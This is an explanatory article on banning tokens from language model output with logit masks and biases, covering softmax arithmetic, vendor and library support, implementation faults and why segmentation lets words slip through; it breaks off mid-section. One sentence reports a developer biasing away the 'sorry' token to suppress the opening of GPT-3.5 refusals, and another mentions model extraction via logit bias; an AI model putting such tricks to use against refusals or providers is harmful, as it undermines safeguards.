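# Banning a single token from a language model's output with a logit mask, and what the ban guarantees

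## Tokens, logits and what a mask changes

A language model writes text in small units called tokens. Before each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and software called the sampler picks one based on those scores. A logit mask sets the logit of a chosen token to minus infinity just before the pick, so the sampler can never choose it. People use masks to keep particular words, names or symbols out of a model's output. Masking takes little compute, requires no retraining, and works on any model whose logits the user can access. However, it rules out less than many users suppose, because of how tokens and logits work.

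### Tokens and token IDs

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The textbook adds that "word" is a simplification, because the models work with tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a control symbol, such as the end-of-text token with which a model ends its output. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, often with the preceding space attached. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an average of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. Other languages break into smaller pieces. For example, one German sentence in the textbook has 12 words and 27 tokens.

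A model's vocabulary is the full list of its tokens, each with a number called the token ID. The model handles tokens only by these IDs, so a mask must also identify a token by its ID. The strings "red", "Red" and " red" (with a space in front) look like one word to a reader, but they can be three tokens with three IDs. For the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI gave the ID 2435 for "time" and 640 for " time". After "Once upon a", the model would normally write the version with the space, so banning only 2435 would not change the output.

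Token IDs also differ between models, sometimes even between two versions of the same product. Willison (2026) noted that Claude Opus 4.7 has a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Anthropic says the same input can now take up to 1.35 times as many tokens. Anyone who keeps a list of banned IDs will probably have to rebuild it when the model changes.

### The generation loop

To write a single token, the model and its sampler go through these steps:

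1. The model reads the text so far, including the prompt, as a sequence of token IDs.
2. From that sequence it computes a hidden state, a list of numbers at the last position in the text.
3. From the hidden state it computes one logit for every token in the vocabulary.
4. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.
5. The sampler picks a token.
6. The software appends that token to the text and returns to step 1, until the sampler picks the end-of-text token or the output reaches a length limit.

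Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the middle steps with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the sampler picks "all", the text becomes "So long and thanks for all". The model then repeats the computation, and "the" gets a probability of 0.77.

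Softmax itself is a short formula. For a token v with logit z(v),

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Exponentiating makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. Two features of the formula matter for bans. Only the differences between logits count, so adding 100 to all of them would change nothing. And a logit of zero is an ordinary score that carries an ordinary probability. If someone replaced the 1.2 for "all" with a zero in the textbook's example, "all" would still come up about 19% of the time. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero, which is why a mask uses minus infinity. (A logit bias, which adds a finite number to the logit, makes a token rarer or commoner but does not exclude it.)

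Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which tends to produce generic and repetitive text. Most systems therefore sample at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. A mask works with either method. When the mask bans the most probable token, greedy decoding picks the second most probable one.

### Reading a token and scoring a token

A token enters the model's arithmetic in two places, and a mask leaves both of them alone.

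On the input side, the model uses a large table called the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the row for each token in the text. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the words "thanks for all the" might become the IDs 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224, and the model fetches the rows with those numbers. The rows then pass through a stack of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or so, which mix in information from the earlier tokens. The output at the last position is the hidden state.

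The other place is the output, where the model uses a second table, the unembedding matrix, again with one row per token. The model computes each token's logit by multiplying the token's row with the hidden state, number by number, and adding up the products. The logit is high when the row points in much the same direction as the hidden state. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical sizes of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens for the vocabulary and 768 to 8,192 numbers for each row. Each pass through the loop therefore turns a few thousand numbers into many thousands of logits, and a ban on one token changes one of them.

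The embedding table has to give the layers something useful to compute with, while the unembedding table has to tell candidate next tokens apart. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the two differ in a version of the small open model OLMo-1B that keeps them separate. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two that are unrelated. The average similarity between a token's embedding row and its unembedding row was 0.012, and it rose only to 0.574 with the best-fitting linear map from one table to the other.

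Some models use a single table for both jobs, which is called weight tying. This saves parameters, which matters most in small models, where these tables make up a large share of the total. Jurafsky and Martin described tying in 2025 as the more common arrangement, but Lopardo and colleagues report that separate tables are now more common among models with several billion parameters. Qwen3 models use one table up to 4 billion parameters and two from 8 billion upwards. *Kronecker Embeddings*, a 2026 paper on token representations, lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 among the models that tie their weights.

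The difference doesn't matter for a mask, because the mask is applied after the multiplication. *CALM* (2026), a method for shortening the reasoning of models that deliberate too long, uses a formula with the same order. It first computes the raw logit as a row of the output matrix times the hidden state, then adds a second term to lower the logit. That term is finite in *CALM*. Setting it to minus infinity would give a logit mask. The mask does not change the output row, the hidden state, or the embedding row that the model uses to read the token when it appears in a prompt.

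Setting the token's unembedding row to zero works less well than a mask. The token then gets a logit of zero, and as the "So long" example shows, a token with a logit of zero can still have a high probability. In a model with tied weights, the edit would also erase the row the model uses to read the token.

### A worked example

For example, a model with a vocabulary of three tokens, " pot", " pan" and " bowl", might compute logits of 8, 6 and 5 for them after the text "To make soup, you'll need a". The user has banned " pot".

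| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logit after the mask | Probability after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " pot" | 8 | 2,981 | 0.84 | −∞ | 0 |
| " pan" | 6 | 403 | 0.11 | 6 | 0.73 |
| " bowl" | 5 | 148 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.27 |

Without the mask, the exponentials add up to about 3,533, of which " pot" contributes 2,981. The mask sets that term to zero, so the sum falls to about 552. The logits of " pan" and " bowl" stay the same, but their probabilities rise because softmax now divides by a smaller number.

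The mask removes the 0.84 probability that " pot" would have had, and softmax redistributes it among the remaining tokens in proportion to the probabilities they already had. The probabilities of " pan" and " bowl" both grow by a factor of about 6.4, so " pan" stays about 2.7 times as likely as " bowl". This step doesn't depend on whether " pan" is a good substitute for " pot". " pan" gets most of the removed probability because it was already more likely than " bowl". If " pot" had started with a probability of 0.01, the ban would hardly have changed the other tokens' probabilities.

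Once the sampler has picked " pan", that token is part of the text, and the model computes its next hidden state from a sentence about a pan. A mask never alters a hidden state directly, but it changes the text from which the model computes all later ones.

Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, write the operation as softmax(z + M), where z is the list of logits and M is a list of the same length, with 0 for each allowed token and minus infinity for each banned one. They use it to stress-test a model by blocking its most probable token at the start of words. XGrammar's *Constrained Decoding* describes a tool that uses the same operation to mask every token that would break a required format, such as JSON.

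Ordinary text generation also uses masking. Many samplers keep only the k most probable tokens at each step. They do this by setting the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, as *DoubtLess* (2026) explains. The recommended k for Qwen3 in reasoning mode is 20, so a normal run masks all but 20 or fewer tokens at each step. A ban differs because someone chooses the token in advance, and it stays excluded however high its original logit is.

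### Why people ban tokens

One reason to ban a token is style. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often break it up with "wait" and "hmm", and some developers suspect that these words lead to needless rechecking. Another reason is to exclude content that doesn't belong. Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a post by the company behind the text game AI Dungeon, recommended a related setting early on to keep unwanted tokens out of its stories. If a model ends its answers too soon, the user can mask the end-of-text token until the output is long enough. A firm may also want to prevent a client's name or an account number from ever appearing in the output.

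These users want different things, and it is easy to assume a ban guarantees more than it does. Someone may assume that a mask settles any of four questions.

At every step where the mask applies, the banned token has zero probability. No prompt can raise that probability, because the mask overwrites whatever logit the model computes from the prompt.

Banning a token does not necessarily remove the word from the output. OpenAI warns in its guide to biasing tokens that a word can still appear with different capitalization or as a sequence of other tokens. Unlike the three-token example above, a real vocabulary has several ways to spell "pot".

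Banning a word may not remove the behaviour it usually accompanies. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) masked "wait", "hmm" and some thirty similar words in two small reasoning models. The words disappeared, but the models still did much of their rechecking. In one arithmetic problem, a model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the question and revised its answer without using a banned word.

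**Is the knowledge gone?** No, the mask changes none of the model's parameters. In the soup example, the model gave " pot" a logit of 8, well ahead of the alternatives, before the mask was applied, and the same text would produce the same logit without the mask. This should matter most to the firm with the client's name.

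## Applying the mask and stating its guarantee

To ban a token, a user finds its ID, chooses between a mask and a bias, passes the setting to the software that runs the model, and checks that the software applies it. The first three steps usually take a few lines of code. The check matters because several common faults remove the ban without causing an error message, and the model still returns an answer.

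### Setting up the ban

The token ID has to come from the tokenizer of the model that will write the text. OpenAI's Python library tiktoken loads the right tokenizer from a model's name, and open models come with their own. OpenAI's example code looks up each ID with a function that raises an error if the text is not a single token. Without this check, a lookup would return two or three IDs for a long word, and a user who banned only the first would also block other words that contain that token.

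As with "time" and " time", the user usually needs the word's token IDs both with and without a leading space. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, part of the manual for a widely used library that runs open models, shows what happens when the bias is on the wrong ID. A small Qwen model completes "The full name of Donald is Donald" with "John Trump Sr." Lowering the logit of "Trump" by 10 changes nothing, but lowering the logit of " Trump" by 10 changes the completion to "John Harper".

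A user can make a word rarer with a bias, but keeping out a word that must never appear, such as a client's name, requires a mask, if the service offers one.

With an open model, the ban is easy to check because the Hugging Face library can return both the raw logits and the processed scores for each step. The banned ID should have a processed score of minus infinity at every step. Checking only the first step can mislead, because a mask may apply only there. Whisper, a speech recognition model, by default blocks the end-of-text token only at the start of the output. In Hugging Face's example, that token's score is minus infinity at the first step and 29.9 at the last.

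Hosted services often don't return processed scores. In that case, the user can write a prompt that almost forces the banned token and send it with and without the ban.

### What the mask guarantees

The guarantee has three conditions:

1. At every position the model generates, the banned token's logit is minus infinity when the sampler makes its pick.
2. Every token in the output comes from such a pick.
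3. At least one other token has a finite logit.

If all three hold, the banned ID has a probability of exactly zero at every step. For a banned token v and a temperature T (a positive number by which the sampler divides all logits before softmax),

p(v) = exp(−∞ / T) / Σ exp(z(u) / T) = 0.

The result holds for any prompt and for output of any length, since the banned token's probability is zero at every step and those zeros add up to zero.

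The guarantee covers one ID, which makes this a token-level ban. A string-level ban would cover the word however the model spells it.

### How much a bias leaves

Adding a bias b to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e^b, where the odds are the probability that the sampler picks the token divided by the probability that it picks anything else. This is because softmax makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit, and the bias multiplies only the biased token's exponential by e^b.

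In the soup example, " pot" has an exponential of 2,981 against 552 for " pan" and " bowl" together, so its odds are about 5.4 to 1. A bias of −5 multiplies those odds by 0.0067, which gives odds of 0.036 and a probability of 3.5%. The table shows the results for other biases, including at a higher temperature.

| Bias on " pot" | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
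| none | 84% | 63% |
| −1 | 67% | 51% |
| −5 | 3.5% | 12% |
| −10 | 0.025% | 1.1% |
| −100 | 2 in 10^43 | 3 in 10^22 |
| −∞ (mask) | 0 | 0 |

With a bias of −5, about 35 of every 1,000 answers that reach this point would still continue with " pot". Reducing that to one in a million would require a bias of about −15.5, but that figure holds only for this sentence. If another prompt raised the logit of " pot" by 10 and left the others alone, the token would still have a probability of about 2% under the same bias. A user who relies on a moderate bias therefore has to guess how far the token's logit will ever rise above the others.

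In ordinary use, nobody will see the difference between a bias of −100 and a mask. A probability of 2 in 10^43 is below the normal range of 32-bit arithmetic, so the software may well round it to zero. OpenAI accurately says only that −100 "strongly discourages" a token. For most users, whether the server applies the bias at all matters much more than this difference.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

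Temperature weakens or strengthens a bias because it divides the bias along with the logits. At temperature 2, a bias of −5 acts like one of −2.5. Minus infinity divided by any positive number is still minus infinity, so temperature has no effect on a mask.

At temperature 0, most software switches to greedy decoding, so a bias either changes which token is chosen or has no effect. Here the logit for " pot" is 2 higher than the logit for " pan", so a bias of −5 is enough to exclude " pot". In a sentence where " pot" led by 7, the sampler would pick it every time despite the same bias.

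Many samplers use top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The mask should come before both. In the soup example with a top-p of 0.8, applying the mask first leaves " pan" at 0.73 and " bowl" at 0.27, and top-p keeps both. If top-p runs first, it keeps only " pot", which has a probability of 0.84. The mask then removes " pot", no token is left, and softmax divides zero by zero.

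vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, uses the safe order. It first applies a list of allowed tokens if the user has set one, then the list of banned words, then any minimum length and logit bias, then penalties for repetition. Sampling comes last, with temperature, top-k and top-p as part of it. The penalties can't undo a mask, because they only subtract finite amounts or multiply by a positive number.

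A finite bias can also produce a probability of exactly zero if top-p removes the token afterwards. With a bias of −5 and a top-p of 0.9, the sampler keeps only " pan" and " bowl", which together have 96% of the probability. With a different prompt, top-p could keep the biased token.

### What current tools offer

The `logit_bias` parameter in OpenAI's API accepts a number from −100 to 100 for each token ID, so it can't be set to minus infinity. OpenAI limits the parameter to "supported Chat Completions models" (Chat Completions is one of its interfaces for developers), but its help page on the parameter doesn't list them. In *GPT-5 update Documentation Errors*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complained that the company keeps no central record of which models don't support which parameters.

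Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Its guide to reasoning models, which covers releases up to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), lists `logit_bias` as unsupported, along with temperature and top-p. A 2025 version of the guide has the same list. The parameter is therefore unavailable for most of OpenAI's recent models on Azure. Some chat models without reasoning do accept it. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer posted code that uses it with gpt-5-chat-latest.

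Google's Gemini API apparently lacked a `logit_bias` parameter in 2025. Someone replying to the post *We need a logit_bias parameter* on Google's developer forum promised to raise it with the product team as a feature request.

Open models give users more control. In the Hugging Face library, the most direct way to ban a single token is `suppress_tokens`, which takes a list of token IDs and sets their scores to minus infinity at every step. `bad_words_ids` does the same for single tokens and can also block sequences. In one example, GPT-2 writes that a cake is "a bit of a mess", and with " mess" banned it writes "a bit of a surprise". A third setting, `sequence_bias`, adds a finite number to the scores.

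vLLM also has both kinds of setting. Its `bad_words` setting takes text instead of IDs. vLLM's code converts each word to tokens and, where the result is a single token, adds minus infinity to its logit at every step. A user who wants to work with IDs can pass a list of allowed tokens that omits the banned one, though the list will be very long. The `logit_bias` setting in vLLM's September 2026 code simply adds a number to the logit, so −100 is a bias there too.

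| Tool | Setting | Change to the token's logit | Mask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, supported models | `logit_bias` | adds −100 to 100 | no |
| OpenAI reasoning models on Azure | none | none | no |
| Hugging Face | `suppress_tokens`, `bad_words_ids` | sets it to −∞ | yes |
| Hugging Face | `sequence_bias` | adds a finite number | no |
| vLLM | `bad_words`, allowed-token list | sets it to −∞ | yes |
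| vLLM | `logit_bias` | adds a finite number | no |

### How the guarantee fails in practice

The arithmetic of a mask is certain, but software has to meet the three conditions, and it often doesn't.

To keep mathematical markup out of GPT-4o's answers, a team set a bias of −100 on tokens 112251 and 46352. They reported in *Gpt4o logit_bias maximum value is too low?* that OpenAI's server suddenly rejected the first token with an error message giving the maximum as 100257, the limit for an older, smaller vocabulary. The calls later worked again without any change on the team's side, and the team attributed the error to a faulty update at OpenAI.

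The error message was lucky, because the second ID, 46352, is below the limit. A server using the older vocabulary could have accepted it and suppressed an unrelated token. Anyone who moves a list of IDs to a new model runs the same risk, because most of the old IDs will be valid in the new vocabulary but stand for different text.

Settings that take words can pick the wrong tokens too. vLLM's code looks up each banned word with and without a leading space, but it adds the version with the space only if both versions have the same number of tokens. Suppose " saucepan" is one token and "saucepan" is two. The code would then ban only the two-token version, and the model could still write " saucepan" mid-sentence. Putting a space in front of the banned word doesn't help, because the code strips the space.

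**Ignored parameters.** A server may accept a parameter and ignore it, which is harder for the user to notice than a refusal. In *API parameter logit_bias is non-functional, not affecting output at all*, a developer reported this problem with `logit_bias`. The developer asked GPT-4o "Is a carrot a fruit?" with a bias of +100 on "Yes" and −100 on "No", and the model answered "No". In another test, "Yes" had a bias of −99 and the model still produced it. The developer reported the same failure for several other OpenAI models.

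This was one person's test, and another developer in the thread had recently seen a bias of −10 work on a version of GPT-4o hosted by Azure. The settings may explain the difference. The failed test used a temperature and a top-p of 0.0001, and the code posted for gpt-5-chat-latest includes a comment that `logit_bias` works only with a temperature of 0 or 1 and a top-p of 1. OpenAI's help page mentions no such restriction. A user should therefore run the check with the finished application's exact settings. A quick way to check is to set a bias of +100 on a harmless token. If the server applies the bias, the model should write that token repeatedly.

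The probabilities that a service returns are not a reliable way to check whether a ban is working. According to a developer in *Logit_bias not working as expected*, OpenAI now calculates them without the bias, after researchers used logit bias and returned probabilities together to extract part of a model. vLLM has a mode that computes the returned probabilities before any ban, so a banned token can appear with a high probability even though the sampler can't pick it.

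Many servers use **speculative decoding** to generate text faster. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model scores them all in one pass. The standard rule accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the large model's probability for the token and q is the draft model's.

If the server masks the large model's scores, the banned token's probability p under that model is zero, so the sampler always rejects it, even if the draft model gives it a high probability. After a rejection, the sampler draws a replacement from the tokens that have a higher probability under the large model than under the draft model, which again excludes the banned one. The draft model therefore doesn't need a mask. But the server must mask the large model's scores at every drafted position, and some versions of vLLM skip this step for `logit_bias`.

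Version 0.11.1 of vLLM did not include `logit_bias` among the settings it treated as incompatible with speculative decoding. Version 0.14.0 wrote a warning to the server's log that the parameter wouldn't work, then started without it. Someone sending requests from another computer would normally never see that log. In code from June 2026, vLLM applies the allowed-token list and the banned words to drafted tokens, but still not `logit_bias`. Only the extra token that the large model adds after it accepts a whole draft goes through the full sampler. A bias that works today could mostly stop working when an operator turns on speculative decoding, so `bad_words` is the safer choice for a ban on vLLM.

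Some developers write their own masking code as a plug-in, which vLLM calls a logits processor. According to vLLM's *Logits Processors*, the developer must declare whether the processor can change which token has the highest logit. If every request in a batch uses greedy decoding, vLLM saves time by skipping processors declared unable to change it. A ban can change the top token, so a developer who mistakenly declares otherwise will lose the ban, but only when every request in the batch is greedy. The fault would be hard to reproduce because it depends on the other requests. On TPUs, Google's AI chips, vLLM doesn't load custom processors.

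A logit mask has no effect on text that an application adds to the model's output, such as a greeting, a legal notice or a passage from a search result. The same is true of text filled in afterwards, as when a firm has the model write "[CLIENT]" and then replaces it with the real name.

Software can also override the sampler during generation. Some servers limit how long a model may reason and force the token that ends the reasoning when the model reaches the limit. In vLLM's code for speculative decoding, this step runs after the bans are applied, so it could override a ban on that token.

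**Conflict with a required format.** When the software also masks tokens to keep the output valid JSON, it may leave only one token available at some steps, such as a closing brace. If the user has banned that token, every logit is minus infinity and the sampler has no token to pick. The request may then fail or produce nonsense unless the software lifts one of the masks.

vLLM lifts a mask in one such case. A minimum-length setting masks the tokens that end the output until the text is long enough. But once a JSON object is complete, ending the output may be the only move the format allows. The September 2026 code then restores the logits of those end tokens, and the output stops before it reaches the minimum length. This exception applies only to the minimum-length setting. If the user has banned the end-of-text token in some other way, the conflict remains.

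### Reasoning text and tool calls

Besides reasoning and answers, many models can write tool calls, which are requests for other software to run a search or a calculation. When users run an open model themselves, the same generation loop produces all of this text, so a mask covers all three kinds unless the software limits it to one.

When the mask bans " pot" everywhere, the model can't search a recipe database for " pot", and if a tool's name contains the banned token, the model can't call that tool in the usual way. A developer who wants the ban only in the answer can write a processor that reads the tokens generated so far and starts masking after the token that ends the reasoning. The reasoning may then contain the banned word, so this works only if readers don't see the reasoning.

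Users can't mask the reasoning of OpenAI's reasoning models on Azure, because the service doesn't support `logit_bias` for them and doesn't return the raw reasoning text. For OpenAI's other models, a developer wrote in *Logit_bias not working as expected* that a bias on other tokens can't influence the model's decision to call a tool, which it makes with its first token. OpenAI's help page doesn't discuss tool calls, so a ban that must also apply to them needs separate testing.

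Microsoft's guide describes one hard constraint for GPT-5 models. A developer can define a custom tool and attach a grammar that the text sent to it must follow. In Microsoft's example, the text must be 1 to 200 characters, excluding line breaks and exclamation marks, followed by one exclamation mark. The rule applies to characters, so it holds whichever tokens the model uses to spell them, but it covers only text the model sends to that tool.

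## Why banning one token does not ban the word

A model can usually still spell a word with other tokens after one token is masked, so keeping the word out of the output requires a string-level ban. Each common way to implement such a ban misses some spellings, blocks harmless text or slows generation.

### Variants with their own IDs

In the thread *[Reproducible] gpt-3.5-turbo logit_bias -100 not functioning*, a developer wanted to stop GPT-3.5 Turbo from opening its refusals with "I'm sorry". Banning "sorry" had no effect until the developer switched to the version with a leading space.

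Capital letters add more variants. Latitude found single tokens for " suddenly", " Suddenly" and "Suddenly" in GPT-3's vocabulary, but none for "suddenly" without the space. The model would need at least two tokens to write "suddenly" directly after a bracket, for example, and banning the three single tokens would not prevent that.

Punctuation adds the most variants. Sam Paech's 2025 script *squash the em-dash* lists the 54 token IDs in the vocabulary of chatgpt-4o-latest, a version of GPT-4o, that contain an em dash or one of two similar dashes. Only six are a lone dash, with or without a space. Another 24 combine a dash with a word, as in "—and", "—the" or "—including". The rest attach a dash to a full stop, a closing quotation mark or a line break, for instance, or contain several dashes in a row. If a user banned only the plain em dash token, the model could still produce an em dash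 before "and" by using the combined token.

Even this list leaves a small gap, because the model could in principle write an em dash one byte at a time. GPT-4o's tokenizer builds its tokens from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and each single byte is also a token. An em dash takes up three bytes, so three tokens that aren't on the list can produce it. Banning those byte tokens too could damage other text, because curly quotation marks start with the same two bytes.

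One developer asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to continue a numbered list with each item in square brackets, and set a bias of −100 on the token " [" (ID 510). The developer reported that the model still wrote " [" about 40% of the time. A bias of that size should reduce the token's probability to practically zero, so either the server didn't apply it properly or other tokens spelled the bracket. Other developers suspected tokens that combine a bracket with neighbouring characters. One of them had given up on banning double quotation marks because the vocabulary has separate tokens for a quotation mark followed by "a", "b", "c" and so on.

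The first developer replied that the expected answer contained only the plain " [" token. The discussion never settled the cause, but the request banned only that token's ID, so the model could have written a space token followed by a "[" token, which looks the same on screen. Pasting the output into a tokenizer wouldn't show the difference, because the tokenizer would join the two characters into the single " [" token.

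### How many ways a word can be cut

A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps between its letters, and each gap can be cut or left uncut, so the word has 2^(n−1) segmentations. "Saucepan" has eight letters, so it has 2^7 = 128. The model can use only the segmentations whose pieces are all in its vocabulary, but that may be all of them. *Using Finite State Machine (FSM) and Rollback Mechanism to Restrict LLM* (Clay, 2024) lists the segmentations of "listen" that are possible with the vocabulary of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. All 32 are possible, from the whole word through "list" + "en" to six single letters. Another 32 start with a space.

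The tokenizer always splits the same text into the same tokens, called the canonical segmentation. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which splits text into bytes and then merges neighbouring pieces in a fixed order. The result is hard to guess. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although "Th" and "ing" are both tokens.

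A model normally sees only canonical segmentations in training, but it can generate others. The tokenizer applies its merge rules when it turns text into tokens. To turn tokens back into text, the software just joins the pieces, as *FragToken* (2026) explains. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, prove that a model that matched its training data perfectly would give every noncanonical segmentation a probability of zero. Real models give these segmentations some probability, because softmax gives every token with a finite logit a nonzero probability, but Phan and colleagues found that it is very low. Vieira and colleagues counted hundreds of segmentations even for "Hello, world", and the canonical one was the most probable.

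### How often models write unusual segmentations

Without a ban, the share of outputs that contain non-canonical tokens depends heavily on the language. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) had models translate, spell-check and rephrase short Wikipedia passages, and checked whether each output used the canonical tokens throughout. The table gives the share of outputs that did not.

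| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing in English | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Spell-checking in English | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| Translation into German | 6.1% | 17.6% |
| Translation into Turkish | 27.6% | 44.4% |

These figures count whole outputs, so the rate per word is much lower. The spell-checking passages contained random typos, which may explain why that task had a higher rate than rephrasing. Commercial models also produce unusual segmentations. In longer German translations by GPT-4o mini, when a word first appeared in an unusual segmentation, the model split it the same way at every later occurrence in 88% of cases.

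Banning a token makes unusual segmentations of the same word more likely, because some of the removed probability goes to tokens that begin another spelling. Suppose a model gives " pot" a probability of 99.9% and " p" a probability of 0.05%. Masking " pot" multiplies every other probability by 1,000, so " p" rises to 50%. The most probable continuation after " p" may well be "ot", which completes the word " pot". The higher the banned token's original probability, the more the probability of a rare spelling increases.

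Latitude ran into a similar problem with GPT-3. When asked for the capital of France, the model gave " Paris" a probability of 41% and " par", the first token of the lower-case " paris", 13%. With a bias of −1 on " Paris", that token stayed just ahead. With a bias of −10, the model answered " paris", written as " par" and "is". The city disappeared only when Latitude also lowered " par", and the answer became "France is a country".

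Splitting a word into pieces does not make it much harder for the model to use. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split prompts into tokens at random and tested three instruction-trained models on 20 benchmarks. Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. When prompts were split into single characters, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. So if a client's banned name gets into the output in fragments, the model can probably keep writing about that client much as before.

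The models in this experiment still answered in canonical tokens. Unusual token splits in the prompt therefore don't seem to make them more likely in the output, although an unusual split in the model's own output tends to persist, as the German translations show. Models without instruction training instead treated the unusual tokens as misspellings and imitated them, with words such as "haviin".

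Models also understand unusual segmentations less well outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages. With random segmentations, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.7% of its average score, while Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. Scores fell most in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. A user who bans a Turkish word should therefore expect it to appear despite the ban more often than an English word would, perhaps with stranger text after it.

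Training can also change how a model segments its output. *FragToken* studies fine-tuning that makes a model persistently segment its output in unusual ways on ordinary prompts, which raises the cost of running it. A list of banned token IDs would do little to stop such a model from writing the word.

### Searching the vocabulary

The simplest remedy is to search the vocabulary and ban every token that contains the string. This works well for a single character such as a dash, because only byte tokens can still produce the character. For a word, it does not block spellings that split the word across several tokens. It also bans unrelated tokens that happen to contain the string. A search for "oh" that ignores capitals returns "Ohio" and "John", and a search for "pot" returns "spot" and "potential".

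Latitude used a narrower search in 2021 for AI Dungeon, which let players ban words such as "suddenly" from their stories. Its filter applied a bias of −100 to every token that matched the banned word exactly, ignoring capitalization and a leading space. Banning "oh" therefore didn't affect "Ohio", but a filter of this kind used to ban the dash would miss tokens such as "—and".

If a word took several tokens, Latitude also lowered the probability of its first token. The company acknowledged that this could keep acceptable but rare words out of the stories, and said it was working on the problem. OpenAI's interface at the time accepted biases for at most 300 tokens per request, which limited how many variants a player's list could cover.

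Banning a list of token IDs can be enough to remove a word in practice. In *I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words* (2026), Schmalbach set a bias of −100 on a list of words typical of AI prose, using the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash. All the watched words disappeared, but the model then repeated the same text until it reached the length limit, so the test shows little about whether the words would have come back in normal prose.

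### Banning the first piece

Lowering the logit of a word's first token also makes every other word that starts with that token less likely. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic". If the tokenizer splits it into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also blocks every other word whose first token is "cat".

Paech and colleagues measured the damage by banning long lists of words and phrases that models overuse. They had Gemma 3 12B write 1,000 pieces of fiction under each condition, and GPT-5 graded the writing out of 100. Banning 2,000 patterns with a bias of −100 made the output unusable. With 8,000, the grade fell to 28, and the text was repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

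These results are weak evidence of what a ban on one word would do, because the lists contained thousands of patterns, including phrases such as "voice barely above a whisper". Banning the first token of that phrase would remove the word "voice" from every story. A user banning only a client's name would lose far less, especially if the name starts with a rare token.

### Banning the last piece

A more precise method masks only the last piece of the word, and only after the model has written all the others. vLLM does this for banned words that take several tokens. To ban "catatonic", it checks at each step whether the most recent token is "cat" and, if so, adds minus infinity to the logit of "atonic" for that step. The model can still write "cat" on its own or follow it with "alogue".

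The method has several gaps:

- It covers one segmentation. If the vocabulary contains "aton" and "ic", the model can write "cat" + "aton" + "ic", because the code compares token IDs and not letters.
- It does not cover capitals. "Catatonic" at the start of a sentence has different IDs, so the user has to ban it separately.
- The code compares only tokens that the model has generated. If the prompt itself ends in "cat", the model can complete the word.

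The method can also leave a fragment in the text, because the model has already written "cat" when the mask takes effect, and the tokens that follow may not complete a word.

A user can also ban the word's other segmentations by adding them to the list, as Hugging Face's `bad_words_ids` setting allows. For "listen" that means a manageable 64 entries, but the number doubles with each additional letter. A 16-letter name could have 2^15 = 32,768 segmentations before counting variants with leading spaces and capitals.

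*Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) compared banning any piece of a word with banning only the complete sequence of pieces. The researchers translated English sentences into Czech, then banned most of the words in the result and translated again. One filter dropped every draft that contained any piece of a banned word, while the other dropped a draft only when all the pieces of a banned word appeared in a row. Without a ban, the translations scored 0.60 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. At the strictest setting, the score fell to −0.34 with the first filter and to 0.06 with the second.

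In the final text, 7% of the banned words still appeared with the first filter and 9% with the second. The count ignored capitalization, but the filters matched exact tokens, so the remaining words were probably variants or the same words split into different tokens.

Neighbouring punctuation can also change a word's canonical segmentation. In a different test, the same researchers included banned words, already split into tokens, in a model's input. The tokenizer had split one of them, the Czech word "útvarového", into two tokens. The model still wrote the word after an opening quotation mark, but as four tokens.

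### Checking the text and stepping back

Software can avoid the problem of segmentations by checking the decoded text. Paech and colleagues built a sampler that works this way:

1. After each new token, the sampler searches the text for banned patterns.
2. If it finds one, it returns to the token where the pattern begins and deletes everything from there on.
3. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1.
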